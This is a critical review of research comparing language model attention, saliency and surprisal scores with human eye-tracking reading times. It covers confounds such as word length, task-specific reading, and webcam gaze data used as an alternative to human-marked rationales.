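In both collections, word length predicts reading times better than BERT's saliency does. Morger and colleagues give figures for two other languages, which show the same pattern. Word length correlates with reading time at 0.85 in German, compared with about 0.8 for the best model scores, and at 0.61 in Russian, compared with about 0.5.

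The last row of the table is a partial correlation, calculated as for Judd's saliency model on the VQA-HAT maps but with word length in place of the central blob. For ZuCo it is

(0.68 − 0.75 × 0.72) / √((1 − 0.75²) × (1 − 0.72²)) ≈ 0.30.

The result for GECO is 0.17. Squaring these figures shows that saliency accounts for about 9% of the variation that length leaves unexplained in ZuCo, and about 3% in GECO. As before, this is only an illustration, because the calculation starts from averages, in this case over many sentences.

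The same calculation for word frequency leaves much more of the agreement, 0.53 for ZuCo and 0.45 for GECO. So length explains more of the agreement than frequency does, even though BERT receives no direct information about word length. It could pick up length indirectly, because long words tend to be rare and to carry more of the meaning.

This also means holding length constant may remove too much. A reader may spend a long time on "soundtrack" both because it has ten letters and because it names the topic of the sentence. BERT's score for the word may be high only for the second reason. The partial correlation removes everything that reading time and BERT's score share with length, including any real agreement about which words matter. A better test would compare words of equal length, such as "soundtrack" and "altogether". Morger and colleagues suggest a similar approach for future work,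 grouping words by length and frequency.

### What model scores add to length and frequency

Morger and colleagues also fitted regressions that predict each word's share of reading time from its length, its frequency and the model's score. The table shows R², the proportion of the variation in reading time that each regression explains, for the single-language BERT models.

| Corpus | Words per sentence | Length and frequency | First-layer attention alone | Saliency alone | Length, frequency and first-layer attention |
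|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GECO, English | 1–69 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| GECO, Dutch | 1–60 | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| ZuCo, English | 1–68 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.60 |
| German textbooks | 5–51 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.79 |
| Russian sentences | 5–13 | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.51 |

These results seem to reverse the earlier ones. In four of the five collections, attention explains more than word length and frequency together, and clearly more than saliency. Morger and colleagues suggest that saliency's relation to reading time is less linear. They also conclude that the models don't fully account for length and frequency, because adding these to the model's score improves the prediction.

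However, the regressions pool words from all sentences, so they have the same problem as the correlations of Bensemann and colleagues. A word's share is larger in short sentences than in long ones, for both readers and attention. Word length and frequency contain no information about sentence length, and the regressions don't include sentence length as a predictor. Much of attention's high R² may therefore come only from differences in sentence length.

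The results for the Russian sentences, which vary little in length, support this explanation. Attention alone reaches an R² of only 0.10 on them, and adding it to word length and frequency raises the R² from 0.49 to 0.51. The results for last-layer attention also support it. Its correlation with reading time within GECO sentences was only 0.18 in the 2021 study, yet it reaches an R² of 0.59 on the English GECO, almost the same as first-layer attention.

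The low R² of saliency may have a similar cause. Hollenstein and Beinborn scaled saliency so that the highest-scoring word in every sentence got 1, which removes much of the information about sentence length. If Morger and colleagues kept this scaling, sentence length gave saliency less of an unfair advantage than it gave attention. Adding saliency to word length and frequency raised R² from 0.30 to 0.39 on ZuCo and from 0.49 to 0.50 on the Russian sentences. Model scores therefore probably predict something beyond word length and frequency, but much less than the 0.72 for GECO suggests. Including the number of words in the sentence as a predictor would show how much.

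### Models that read from left to right

Unlike the older BERT family, most current language models are decoder-only. They predict the next word from the previous ones, and a word can't attend to anything after it. Mouratidi and Poesio compared BERT with one such model, Llama 3.1-8B, on the part of ZuCo in which 12 people read 300 Wikipedia sentences normally. Both models received instructions before each sentence, similar to those given to the readers. The scores are averages over six measures of gaze.

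| Score | BERT | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, best layer | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Attention flow | 0.74 | −0.11 |
| Gradient saliency | 0.68 | 0.27 |

BERT's results agree well with the earlier studies. Llama matches the readers much less closely, and attention flow, the best-matching score for BERT, is the worst for Llama. Mouratidi and Poesio suggest that learning to predict the next word may produce less human-like attention than learning to fill gaps from both sides. They also point out that Llama has about 70 times as many parameters as BERT, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reading direction.

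Another possible reason is that the scores are poorly suited to decoder-only models. If a model always divided its attention equally among the current word and all earlier ones, the first word of a five-word sentence would receive 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 ≈ 2.28 in total and the last word only 0.2. The first word would score 11 times as high purely because of its position. With 20 words of instructions in front, the ratio would still be more than five. People don't spend five times as long on the first word of every sentence as on the last, so this bias can hide any agreement between the scores and human gaze.

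Abnar and Zuidema had already recommended correcting for this bias towards early words before applying attention flow to decoders, and Hollenstein and Beinborn warned that saliency would show the same bias. Bensemann and colleagues excluded left-to-right models. Mouratidi and Poesio corrected Llama's flow scores by position but suspect the correction weakened the signal. The −0.11 is therefore weak evidence that Llama processes sentences differently from people.

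BERT's lead may also be partly due to word length. Its attention correlated strongly with length and frequency, while Llama's scores were more closely related to surprisal, a measure of how unexpected a word is. A score that tracks length will match reading times better, regardless of why it tracks length. Adding Llama's raw attention or saliency to regressions that already included length, frequency, word type and surprisal still improved predictions on new data. But the listed predictors don't include sentence length, and the gaze measures were again each word's share of the sentence total.

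A second comparison also favours BERT. In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) recorded the eye movements of 24 people as they judged answers to prompts, which differs from ordinary reading. BERT and RoBERTa matched their reading times better than Llama, Mistral and Phi did, and Llama 2 matched them better than Llama 3 and 3.1. Among the decoders, the middle and upper layers usually matched best, whereas Mouratidi and Poesio found the best match in Llama's second layer. The difference could come from the task or from how each study calculated attention, so neither result establishes which layer is most human-like.

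### Predicting backward eye movements from attention

The studies so far compared the model's scores directly with reading times. Others use some of the human data to fit a predictor, which combines the model's internal numbers into a forecast of eye movements, and then test it on the rest. A fitted predictor can succeed where a direct comparison fails. For example, if an attention head consistently gives high weight to the words that people skip, its scores correlate negatively with reading time, but a regression can give them a negative coefficient and predict reading time well. Success therefore shows that the model contains information about reading, but not that it gives most weight to the words people look at longest.

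In *Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) used this approach to predict backward eye movements, such as a reader's jump from the end of a sentence to "alone". They compared three language models with vision-language models built from them, and gave all of them only text. The human data came from 52 people who read 148 sentences from five science articles while in a brain scanner.

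For each of 7,421 pairs of words within sentences, the researchers counted how often each reader jumped back from the later word to the earlier one. They predicted these counts from the model's attention from the later word to the earlier one. This suits left-to-right models, which can only attend backwards. When a word consisted of several pieces, they summed the attention it received and averaged the attention it gave. They used a ridge regression, which penalises large weights to reduce the risk of fitting noise. They trained it on four articles and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until they had tested it on every article.

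| Language model | Vision-language model | Better at predicting backward movements | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | Qwen2-VL-7B | Vision-language model | 0.0072 |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | DeepSeek-VL-7B | Vision-language model | 0.0020 |
| Mistral-7B | Idefics2-8B | No clear difference | 0.1711 |

The vision-language model also had the advantage in a smaller Qwen2 pair (p = 0.0207). Wu and colleagues call the advantage modest. In each of the three larger pairs, the same attention weights predicted brain activity almost equally well for the two models.

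The vision-language models had trained on more text as well as on images, so the images alone may not explain why they read more like people. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects. The third pair is consistent with either explanation. Idefics2 stayed closer to its parent because its developers adapted the original network with small add-on weights instead of retraining all of it. A p-value of 0.17 also doesn't establish that this pair differs from the other two.

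Word length is less of a problem here than in the earlier comparisons. Both models in a pair read the same sentences, so word length alone can't explain why one predicts better. Other simple properties could still matter, such as the distance between words. Backward jumps are mostly short, so a model whose attention indicates this distance more clearly might predict them better without understanding the sentence in a more human way.

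The method follows Gao, Ma and colleagues' *Increasing alignment of large language models with language processing*. They found that larger models' attention predicted backward eye movements better, but models trained to follow instructions did no better than models of the same size without that training.

### Predicting reading times from surprisal and hidden states

Model size seems to have the opposite effect when researchers predict reading times from surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave a word. A word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, and people tend to read words with high surprisal more slowly. According to *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026), surprisal fits reading times less well as models become larger and more powerful, and word frequency alone appears to explain much of its effect. So whether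 a larger model looks more human-like depends on which measure researchers take from the model and which eye movements they predict.

Surprisal also differs from attention and saliency scores in that it measures how unexpected a word was rather than how much the word contributed to an output. A good fit between surprisal and reading times is therefore weak evidence that gaze can validate an attribution.

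Tsipidi, Kiegeland and colleagues (2026), in *Probing for Reading Times*, predicted reading times from all the numbers in a word's vector instead of a single score such as surprisal. Their main model, mGPT, has 24 layers with 2,048 numbers per word in each. In English, vectors from early layers predicted first fixation duration and gaze duration better than surprisal did. For total reading time, which includes later returns to a word, surprisal was often as good or better. In Greek, Hebrew, Russian and Turkish, single scores were frequently as good as the vectors or better, depending on the measure.

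The success of early layers is consistent with the results for BERT's first layer, since both suggest that simple properties of words account for much of the match. But a regression with 2,048 adjustable weights can find useful patterns in almost any rich description of a word. Riccio and Maturo (2026), in *The Depth of a Prediction*, cite evidence that untrained networks reproduce much of the fit that such large sets of predictors achieve. These studies therefore need an untrained network as a baseline, just as direct correlations need word length.

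Riccio and Maturo tested a much simpler predictor with strict controls. They computed a word's surprisal after every layer and measured where most of the change happens. Their measure, resolution depth, is the average position of the changes, weighted by their size, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose surprisal over four layers goes from 10 to 4, 3, 2 and 2 for one word, and from 10 to 10, 9, 8 and 2 for another. Both words end with the same surprisal, but resolution depth is 0.22 for the first, where most of the drop comes early, and 0.78 for the second, where most of it comes late.

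Across ten models and eight collections of English reading data, including GECO and ZuCo, people read late-resolving words more slowly than equally surprising words that resolve early. The comparison controlled for length, frequency, surprisal and several other properties. Accounting for how late a word resolves improved predictions of new data by only 0.00026 natural-log units per word, making the measured reading times about 0.026% more probable per word. This gain was statistically significant when the researchers pooled all the data (p = 0.001), but not when they treated the eight collections as a sample of possible ones (p = 0.37). The measure predicted reading times better than a version with the layers shuffled in seven of the eight collections, and it gave no gain in untrained networks.

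## Reading for a task: question answering, sentiment and relations

Most participants in the sentence-reading studies had no specific question to answer. People reading to answer a question have a reason to look longer at the words that answer it, so their gaze might better show which words a model should use for the same question. In the studies so far, though, much of the gaze during a task still looks like ordinary reading. The importance scores that best identify the words a classifier needs are also among those that agree least with people.

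### Closeness to people and correct answers on film plots

Sood and colleagues (2020) recorded the gaze of 23 native English speakers as they read film plots of 200 to 250 words and answered questions about them. To compare models with people, they used 32 plots, each with gaze from about five people who could see the plot, the question and five possible answers. A word's human score is its share of all the gaze on the plot.

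The models were an LSTM, a CNN and XLNet, a transformer pretrained on large amounts of other text. For each model, the researchers averaged the attention of the nine best versions. For every plot, they calculated the Kullback-Leibler divergence between human and model attention, which is lower when the two are more similar. They correlated this divergence with the number of versions that answered the question correctly.

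| Network | Accuracy | Correlation of divergence with number of correct versions | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 84.4% | −0.73 | < 0.001 |
| CNN | 82.6% | −0.72 | < 0.001 |
| XLNet | 91.0% | −0.16 | 0.381 |

The LSTM and the CNN did better on plots where their attention was closer to people's, while XLNet showed no clear relationship. Sood and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't force every kind of model to imitate human attention.

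The strong correlations depend heavily on the choice of plots. The researchers picked 16 hard plots, on which most of the LSTMs and CNNs had failed, and 16 easy ones, on which most had succeeded, and left out those in between. If every version failed on the hard plots and succeeded on the easy ones, and every easy plot had a lower divergence than every hard one, the correlation would be −0.87 even with no relation between divergence and success within each group. Much of the −0.73 could therefore come from any difference between the two groups. For example, easy questions may have an obvious answer passage that attracts both people and models, as in VQA-MHUG. The easy plots also had different readers, five people who joined for a second experiment.

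XLNet made almost no mistakes on these plots, so the number of correct versions hardly varied and its result is weak evidence about its architecture. Sood and colleagues write that all nine versions always answered correctly, but presumably there were a few errors, because otherwise no correlation could have been calculated.

XLNet matched human gaze significantly worse than the LSTM did, but its difference from the CNN was not significant (p = 0.17). The result also depends on which weights one compares. For XLNet, the researchers used the last layer, which matched readers poorly in other transformers. The LSTM has separate attention for words and for sentences, and they used only the word weights because the sentence weights put almost all the attention on one sentence. Including them would have made the LSTM's divergence from human gaze very large, since people read the whole plot.

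### Sentiment and relations in ZuCo

ZuCo contains sentences that people read with and without a task. *ZuCo, a simultaneous EEG and eye-tracking resource for natural sentence reading* (Hollenstein, Rotsztejn and colleagues, 2018) describes the first 12 readers, who read 300 Wikipedia sentences normally, with an occasional question about the content. In another set of 407, they looked for a particular relation, such as a person's employer or an award someone had won, and reported whether each sentence contained it. They spent an average of 4.2 seconds per sentence on this task, compared with 7.2 seconds in normal reading, and skipped more words.

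The same people also read 400 sentences from film reviews, and had to rate the film after only 47 of them. Hollenstein and colleagues class this as normal reading, but *Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?* (Eberle, Brandl and colleagues, 2022) treats it as reading for sentiment, meaning whether a review is positive or negative. The label "task-specific" fits the relation sentences much better.

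Eberle and colleagues compared the 12 readers' average fixation times with scores from the pretrained transformers BERT, RoBERTa and T5. They also trained two small networks from scratch on each task, a CNN and a network with a single layer of attention. For these two networks they used layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that starts with the output score and passes it back through the network, dividing it at each step among the inputs that contributed to it.

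### The E-Z Reader

The study has two baselines that use no information about the task. One is word rarity, based on how often a word occurs in a large collection of British English. The other is the E-Z Reader, a computer simulation of eye movements in reading. Its central assumption is that progress in recognising words determines when the eyes move, as Reichle and Reingold (2013) explain in *Neurophysiological constraints on the eye-mind link*.

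The simulated reader attends to one word at a time and processes it in two stages. The first is a familiarity check. As soon as it ends, the simulation starts to prepare an eye movement to the next word. The second stage finishes identifying the current word, and attention then moves to the next one. Preparing an eye movement takes about 125 to 200 milliseconds, so attention can reach the next word before the eyes do, and part of the work on that word is already done when they land on it. Reichle and Reingold argue that this head start is necessary. Seeing and beginning to recognise a word takes about 148 milliseconds of a 240-millisecond fixation, so without the head start only 92 would remain to prepare the next movement.

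In the simulation, the familiarity check takes longer for rare words and for words that are hard to predict from the context. It also takes longer for long words, according to *New Perspectives on Serialism and Parallelism in Oculomotor Control During Reading*, because more of their letters lie away from the centre of gaze. The simulation is weaker on the effects of higher-level language processing, a shortcoming that *Not all grammar errors are equally noticed* describes as widely acknowledged. It also does not account for whether the reader is looking for an employer or an award.

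### Which scores match the readers

The table shows rank correlations with the readers' fixation times, averaged over sentences.

| Score for each word | Sentiment | Relations |
|---|---|---|
| E-Z Reader | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Word rarity | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| BERT, attention flow | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| BERT trained on the task, attention flow | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| T5, attention flow | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| RoBERTa, attention flow | 0.52 | 0.46 |
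| BERT, last-layer attention | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Small attention network, attention weights | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Small attention network, relevance | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| CNN, relevance | 0.26 | 0.18 |

BERT matches the readers about as well as the E-Z Reader does, but only when its attention is measured with attention flow, which traces attention back through the layers. Eberle and colleagues conclude that one has to account for this layered structure. Even when they picked the best-matching head in the last layer for each sentence, the match was generally worse than with flow.

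The tracing may matter less than they suggest. Flow that starts from BERT's first layer scores 0.63 and 0.60, almost the same as flow from the last. This flow crosses only one layer, so it amounts to first-layer attention. The small network's attention weights also reach 0.61 on the relation sentences without tracing. As in the study of four languages, last-layer attention seems to be the exception.

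Training BERT on the task did not change how closely its attention matched the gaze of people doing that task. Eberle and colleagues point to earlier findings that a pretrained transformer already has more attention patterns than it needs, and that further training mainly changes the later layers. Attention flow may also have missed such changes, since it gives nearly the same result whichever layer it starts from.

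Lopez-Cardona and colleagues found something similar with plain attention weights when people judged chatbot answers. Attention in the original Llama 3.1 generally matched the readers' gaze better than attention in two versions trained further, one to follow instructions and one to score answers. Three models trained to score answers matched the readers' gaze more closely when they received both the prompt and the answer, as the readers had.

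### Rare words and nouns

Eberle and colleagues sorted words by their probability under a simple language model. The transformers matched the readers less well on unpredictable words than on predictable ones, a weakness not visible in the averages. In the film reviews, they outperformed the E-Z Reader only on words with a probability above 0.03. On the least predictable words, the E-Z Reader still correlated with the readers at 0.3 to 0.4.

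Within some word classes, attention flow is also a poor guide to which words people look at longer. In the film reviews, its correlation with fixation times was 0.16 among nouns, 0.16 among verbs and 0.12 among proper nouns, while the E-Z Reader's correlation was about equally good in every class. Much of the transformers' overall agreement must therefore come from separating one class from another, for example by scoring nouns higher than "the" and "of".

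Word length probably explains part of this gap, because nouns vary a lot in length and E-Z Reader takes length into account. Eberle and colleagues mention that transformers don't capture the effect of length on gaze. They did not include length as a separate baseline, although it had correlated with reading times at 0.75 in the earlier ZuCo analysis, higher than any score in the table.

### The same 48 sentences with and without a task

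Forty-eight Wikipedia sentences appeared in both sets, so the same 12 people read them once normally and once while looking for a relation. Fixation times from the two readings correlated at 0.72. The next table shows how well each score matched the two readings.

| Score for each word | Normal reading | Relation task | Task score as a share of normal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, attention flow | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
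| BERT trained on the task, attention flow | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| RoBERTa, attention flow | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.92 |
| T5, attention flow | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.94 |
| E-Z Reader | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| Word rarity | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| BERT trained on the task, last-layer attention | 0.15 | 0.23 | 1.53 |

Each model received the same sentence in both cases, so its scores were identical and only the human data changed. Eberle and colleagues conclude that attention flow reflects normal reading but not the changes that come with a task. Last-layer attention matched task reading better than normal reading, though the match was still weak at 0.23. They suggest that the later layers may be more specialised for solving tasks.

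Noisier data could also explain the fall from 0.69 to 0.62. People spent about 40% less time on each sentence during the relation task, so their average fixation times rest on less data and are probably noisier. Noise lowers every correlation by the same factor, and five of the six falling scores in the table drop by a similar factor, between 0.90 and 0.94. For example, if the reliability of the fixation times were 0.90 in normal reading and 0.73 in the task, that difference alone would turn 0.69 into 0.62. Two identical reading patterns would then correlate at only √(0.90 × 0.73) ≈ 0.81, so the underlying patterns could be much more similar than a correlation of 0.72 suggests.

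The order of the sessions is another problem. Everyone read the sentences normally in the first session and with the task in the second, so the task reading was also a second reading, and repetition alone changes how people read. Gruteke Klein, Meiri and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Surprisal on Reading Times in Information Seeking and Repeated Reading*, found that language models' surprisal predicts reading times less well when people reread a text, even without a question in mind.

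Gaze from people who weren't looking for a relation predicted gaze during the task better than any model did. As with the images in AiR-D, much of the gaze doesn't depend on the task. A model can therefore score 0.6 against task gaze by matching what people do in any reading. Testing whether it also matches the task-specific part would require comparing it with the *difference* in gaze between reading with and without the task.

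### When readers know the question

Longer texts show this difference more clearly, because the evidence is in one place and the rest is less relevant. Malmaud, Levy and Berzak (2020), in *Bridging Information-Seeking Human Gaze and Machine Reading Comprehension*, recorded 269 people reading paragraphs from newspaper articles. One group saw a question before the paragraph and the other only afterwards. For every question, annotators had marked a critical span, the passage that contains the essential information.

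People who already knew the question spent more time per word inside the critical span than outside it, while the others spent slightly less. Both groups read the same paragraphs with the same critical spans, so word length can't explain the difference. Those who knew the question also finished the paragraph sooner and answered more accurately (86.9% against 81.9%).

So gaze can show where people find the evidence for an answer, at least on average. But when readers don't yet know what to look for, their gaze over the same paragraph shows little trace of where the evidence is. Malmaud and colleagues add that the match between gaze and the critical span varies with the question and the text. They also excluded readers who answered wrongly, so their figures describe only successful searches.

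Telling a language model the question doesn't necessarily bring it closer to these readers. Gruteke Klein and colleagues used the OneStop recordings, in which half of the readers saw the question first, and calculated each word's surprisal with and without the question in front of the paragraph. Adding the question did not significantly improve the prediction of reading times (p = 0.25), and the results were similar across models of up to 70 billion parameters. One explanation they consider is that people skim irrelevant passages, largely regardless of how hard the words are to process. Surprisal doesn't indicate whether a passage is relevant. In Zhang's picture experiments, where the models named places to look, stating the goal did bring them closer to people with that goal.

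### Giving a classifier the most important words first

Eberle and colleagues also tested whether the words people look at longest are the ones a model needs. In this input-reduction test, they took a BERT classifier trained on the task and gave it only the word that a score ranked highest, then the top two, and so on. After each step, they recorded the probability of the correct label. A good ranking makes this probability rise early.

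In an invented example, a classifier receives the words of the review "The cinematographer's second documentary is dull" one at a time, in ranked order. It gives "negative" a probability of 0.5 until it receives "dull", and 0.9 from then on. A ranking that puts "dull" first averages 0.9 over the six steps. A reader may well spend longer on "cinematographer's", "documentary" and "second" than on "dull". If "dull" comes fourth in a ranking by her reading times, the average is (3 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.9) / 6 = 0.7.

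The relevance scores of the two small networks did best on both tasks, ahead of attention flow from any transformer. In the film reviews, the CNN's scores ranked more adjectives at the top, while the other rankings tended to start with nouns. Ordering words by frequency did worse than a random order.

Human gaze ranked just below the small networks on the relation sentences. On the film reviews, it did no better than the E-Z Reader, which has no information about sentiment. The instructions may explain the difference, because readers had to find a relation in every Wikipedia sentence but rarely had to judge a review. Their gaze on the reviews therefore probably reflects ordinary reading.

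The good result on relations may also be due to the decisive words being mostly names, which people look at for a long time anyway because they tend to be rare. The E-Z Reader put fewer names first than the other rankings did and gave too much weight to punctuation, so beating it doesn't prove that the task guided people's gaze. A useful control would be to rank the words of the 48 repeated sentences by normal reading times, since the task would have added nothing if that ranking did equally well.

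Eberle and colleagues interpret the results as a trade-off in which people and pretrained transformers spread their attention over many words, as normal reading requires, but are therefore less efficient at picking out what matters for a particular task. On the film reviews, human gaze was as concentrated as if it were divided equally among about 11 words. The equivalent number was 12 for BERT's attention flow, 8 for the CNN's relevance scores and between 4 and 5 for the small attention network's relevance scores. Eberle and colleagues conclude that more concentrated scores are more faithful to the model.

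A more likely reason than concentration is that the small networks had learned from the same labelled sentences as the classifier, and so had picked up which words go with which label. Concentration can't be the direct cause, because the test uses only the ranking of the words by score. Squaring every score would make the scores more concentrated without changing the ranking or the result.

The test also measures something narrower than faithfulness in the usual sense, because all the rankings went to the same kind of BERT classifier. The CNN's success shows that its relevance scores find words that influence BERT's predictions, but not that they correctly describe the CNN's own computation. A fragment such as "documentary dull" is also unlike the sentences BERT learned from, so BERT may respond erratically to the first few words. A reader who spends time on "not" or "by" may need the word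 to work out whether the review is negative or who founded the company, so human reading isn't necessarily inefficient just because a classifier can manage with fewer words.

Eberle and colleagues nevertheless call gaze a promising way to evaluate a model's faithfulness and trustworthiness, but their own results give reason for caution. The CNN's relevance scores were among the best at finding the words that determined BERT's output, yet they correlated with gaze at only 0.26 and 0.18, even though the researchers chose the method's settings to maximize agreement with people. Selecting a score by its agreement with gaze would have favored BERT's attention flow, which was worse at finding those words.

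## Gaze compared with evidence that people mark, and differences between readers

Researchers often test explanation methods against rationales, the words that people deliberately mark as the evidence for an answer. Marking takes time, and the instructions influence what people mark, so gaze might be a more natural reference that is quicker to collect. In *Evaluating Webcam-based Gaze Data as an Alternative for Human Rationale Annotations*, Brandl, Eberle and colleagues (2024) tested this with webcam recordings. Explanation methods often ranked similarly whether they were compared with gaze or with rationales, although gaze was a poor guide to which words people had marked.

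### Marked answers and webcam readers

The recordings come from the dataset described in *WebQAmGaze* (Ribeiro, Brandl and colleagues, 2023). Participants saw a question, read a Wikipedia paragraph, pressed a key as soon as they found the answer, and then typed it. During the task, a free program called WebGazer estimated their gaze from their own webcams.

Brandl and colleagues used the answers that crowdworkers had already marked in each paragraph as rationales. These are two or three words long on average. If the question is "Who designed the bridge?", the rationale is only the designer's name. A reader also needs the words "designed" and "bridge" to know that this is the right name, so gaze and rationale would differ even with a perfect eye tracker.

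| Language | Readers | Texts | Average answer length (words or word pieces) | Average WebGazer accuracy | Answer recovered from gaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 126 | 71 | 2.6 | 30.6% | about 60% |
| Spanish | 51 | 42 | 2.9 | 38.4% | about 60% |
| German | 19 | 25 | 1.6 | 39.0% | about 70% |

WebGazer accuracy is the share of gaze estimates that fell within 100 pixels of a target while the participant was looking at it. The last column gives the chance that a word from the answer received more reading time than a word from the rest of the text, so guessing would give 50%.

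### How reliable are cheap recordings?

On the most common screen size in WebQAmGaze, WebGazer missed its targets by an average of 113 pixels. Words were 40 pixels high and lines in the short paragraphs were about 72 pixels apart, so an error of that size can put a fixation on the wrong line. Only 62% of fixations landed on a word.

Belopolsky and Perdreau (2026) measured a similar weakness in *How Well Does Webcam Eye Tracking Work "in the Wild"?* The webcam tracker WebGazer had an average error of 4.51 cm, or about 4.3 degrees at a viewing distance of 60 cm, compared with about 0.5 degrees for good laboratory trackers. A newer webcam tracker, made by a company the two co-founded, had an error of 2.18 cm, which is still more than the usual distance between lines of text. Because of such errors, *Attention, not scale, drives human-AI alignment in multimodal language prediction* (2023) compares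 webcam gaze with model attention only by region of the screen.

Webcam eye tracking is less accurate for people who wear glasses. When Brandl and colleagues recorded ten people on the same laptop under the same lighting, WebGazer's accuracy averaged 54% for those without glasses and 20% for those with them. A webcam dataset may therefore represent people without glasses better.

Ribeiro and colleagues recorded 600 people but kept only 353. They excluded most of the others for answering too few questions correctly or for having a webcam that delivered fewer than ten frames per second. Paid workers received $7 for ten texts, so nine readers cost $6.30 per text, not counting bonuses or discarded recordings. Asking a few people to mark a two-word answer could well be cheaper.

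Ribeiro and colleagues checked the quality of their webcam data by including texts that other people had read in laboratories. Relative fixation durations from webcam and laboratory readers correlated at 0.76 for a Turkish text with 117 webcam readers, but at only 0.35 for one with four. For the four English texts, with 13 to 75 readers each, the correlations were between 0.58 and 0.64. Removing the worst-calibrated recordings made little difference.

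Word length probably accounts for much of this agreement, as it did in the laboratory comparisons of gaze with model scores. Webcam error alone can also produce a length effect. On the screen, "competitive" was 150 pixels wide and "in" was 48, so if the gaze estimates scattered randomly over the text, about three times as many would land on "competitive". Recording more people would not remove this effect.

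### Can gaze recover the marked answer?

In English and Spanish, gaze identified the marked words only slightly better than chance. The better result for German may come from its shorter answers. In the English data, recovery was about ten percentage points higher for short answers than for long ones.

Even the 60% doesn't show that people looked longer at the answer. Suppose a reader gives every word the same amount of time and presses the key when she reaches the answer. All the words after it then get zero. If the answer is words 20 and 21 of a 100-word paragraph, its words beat the 79 later words and tie with the 19 earlier ones, for a score of

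(79 + 0.5 × 19) / 98 ≈ 90%.

The score is about 55% if the answer is words 90 and 91, and it averages 75% over all answer positions. In the English data, answers were harder to recover when they came later in the text, and Brandl and colleagues suspect that people stopped reading once they found the answer. Scoring only the words up to the answer would remove the advantage that comes from stopping there.

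Ribeiro and colleagues found that people spent slightly longer per word inside the answer than outside it, as Malmaud and colleagues had found in the laboratory for longer passages of evidence. But the share of reading time spent on the answer was about the same whether people answered correctly or not (p = 0.93). The main difference was that people who answered wrongly took longer overall, 28.9 seconds compared with 23.2.

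Better recordings may improve the recovery of answers from gaze. For two sets of English texts, Brandl and colleagues also recorded unpaid volunteers at home, whose WebGazer accuracy was 43.4%, compared with 23.8% for paid workers. Median scores for recovering the answers from the volunteers' gaze were 77% to 81%. Brandl and colleagues credit the better tracking, but the volunteers may also have read more carefully. Ribeiro and colleagues found that paid workers spent less time than volunteers on one of the longer texts. In the full dataset, excluding poorly tracked readers and wrong answers improved recovery only slightly.

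### Five explanation methods under two references

Brandl and colleagues trained four multilingual relatives of BERT (mBERT, its compact version, and XLM-R in two sizes) to find the answer in a paragraph. They then scored the words in five ways:

- average attention in the first layer
- average attention in the last layer
- attention rollout, which multiplies the tables of attention weights from successive layers
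- Gradient × Input, which multiplies each input number by its gradient
- layer-wise relevance propagation, the method that Eberle and colleagues used for their small networks

Relevance propagation recovered the marked answers with scores of 67% to 96%, depending on the model and language. The three attention measures mostly scored below 65%, about the same as gaze. Relevance propagation scored high partly because the models had learned to output exactly the words that people marked. Brandl and colleagues also kept only questions that the model answered at least roughly correctly. *Unifying VXAI* points out that comparisons with rationales assume that a model with the right answer used the intended evidence. A model could instead answer a "when" question by picking the only year in the paragraph, and its explanation would still match the rationale.

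To rank the five methods, the researchers sorted the words by each method's score. Going down the list, they kept one running total of the model's importance scores and another of the human evidence, which was either reading time or the marked answer. They plotted one total against the other and measured the area under the curve. The area is 0.5 if the two totals grow at the same rate, and smaller if the model gives its top words a larger share than people do.

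This measure depends on how concentrated a method's scores are as well as on their order. Suppose readers split their time 60:40 between two words. A method that gives the words 0.6 and 0.4 gets an area of 0.5. Another that gives them 0.9 and 0.1 ranks them in the same order but gets only 0.35. A method that finds answers well and concentrates its scores on a few words could therefore do badly when compared with reading times that are spread fairly evenly.

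The rankings of methods based on gaze and on the marked answers were significantly correlated in nine of the twelve combinations of model and language, with coefficients from 0.52 to 0.97. Gradient-based methods generally did better than attention-based ones when compared with the marked answers. The order was less consistent with gaze, and first-layer attention tended to rank higher. For the larger XLM-R, first-layer attention tended to rank first in both comparisons.

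Comparisons with gaze and with rationales therefore give different results for first-layer attention, which had matched reading times well in earlier studies. Someone choosing between first-layer attention and a gradient-based method could make a different choice depending on which reference they use.

### How two references can agree on methods and disagree on words

In this invented example, the question is again "Who designed the bridge?", and three explanation methods each pick their two most important words.

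| Word | Share of marked evidence | Share of reading time | Picked by |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0.02 | C |
| stone | 0 | 0.14 | – |
| bridge | 0 | 0.16 | – |
| was | 0 | 0.04 | B |
| designed | 0 | 0.24 | – |
| by | 0 | 0.04 | C |
| Maria | 0.5 | 0.12 | A |
| Lindqvist | 0.5 | 0.24 | A, B |

The marked evidence on the chosen words adds up to 1.0 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C, and the reading time adds up to 0.36, 0.28 and 0.06. The methods rank A, B, C on both references, even though readers spent 64% of their time on unmarked words and the two columns have a rank correlation of only about 0.3. Method C picks "The" and "by", so it would come last on almost any sensible reference.

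If a fourth method picked "designed" and "bridge", the two rankings would no longer agree. It would score 0.40 against reading time, the highest of the four, and 0 against the marked answer, the same as C. Similar rankings may therefore show only that the methods tested were easy to tell apart.

Rankings of only a few methods are also likely to agree by chance. Two unrelated rankings of three methods are identical one time in six. For five methods, 27 of the 120 possible orders correlate at 0.5 or more with any given ranking.

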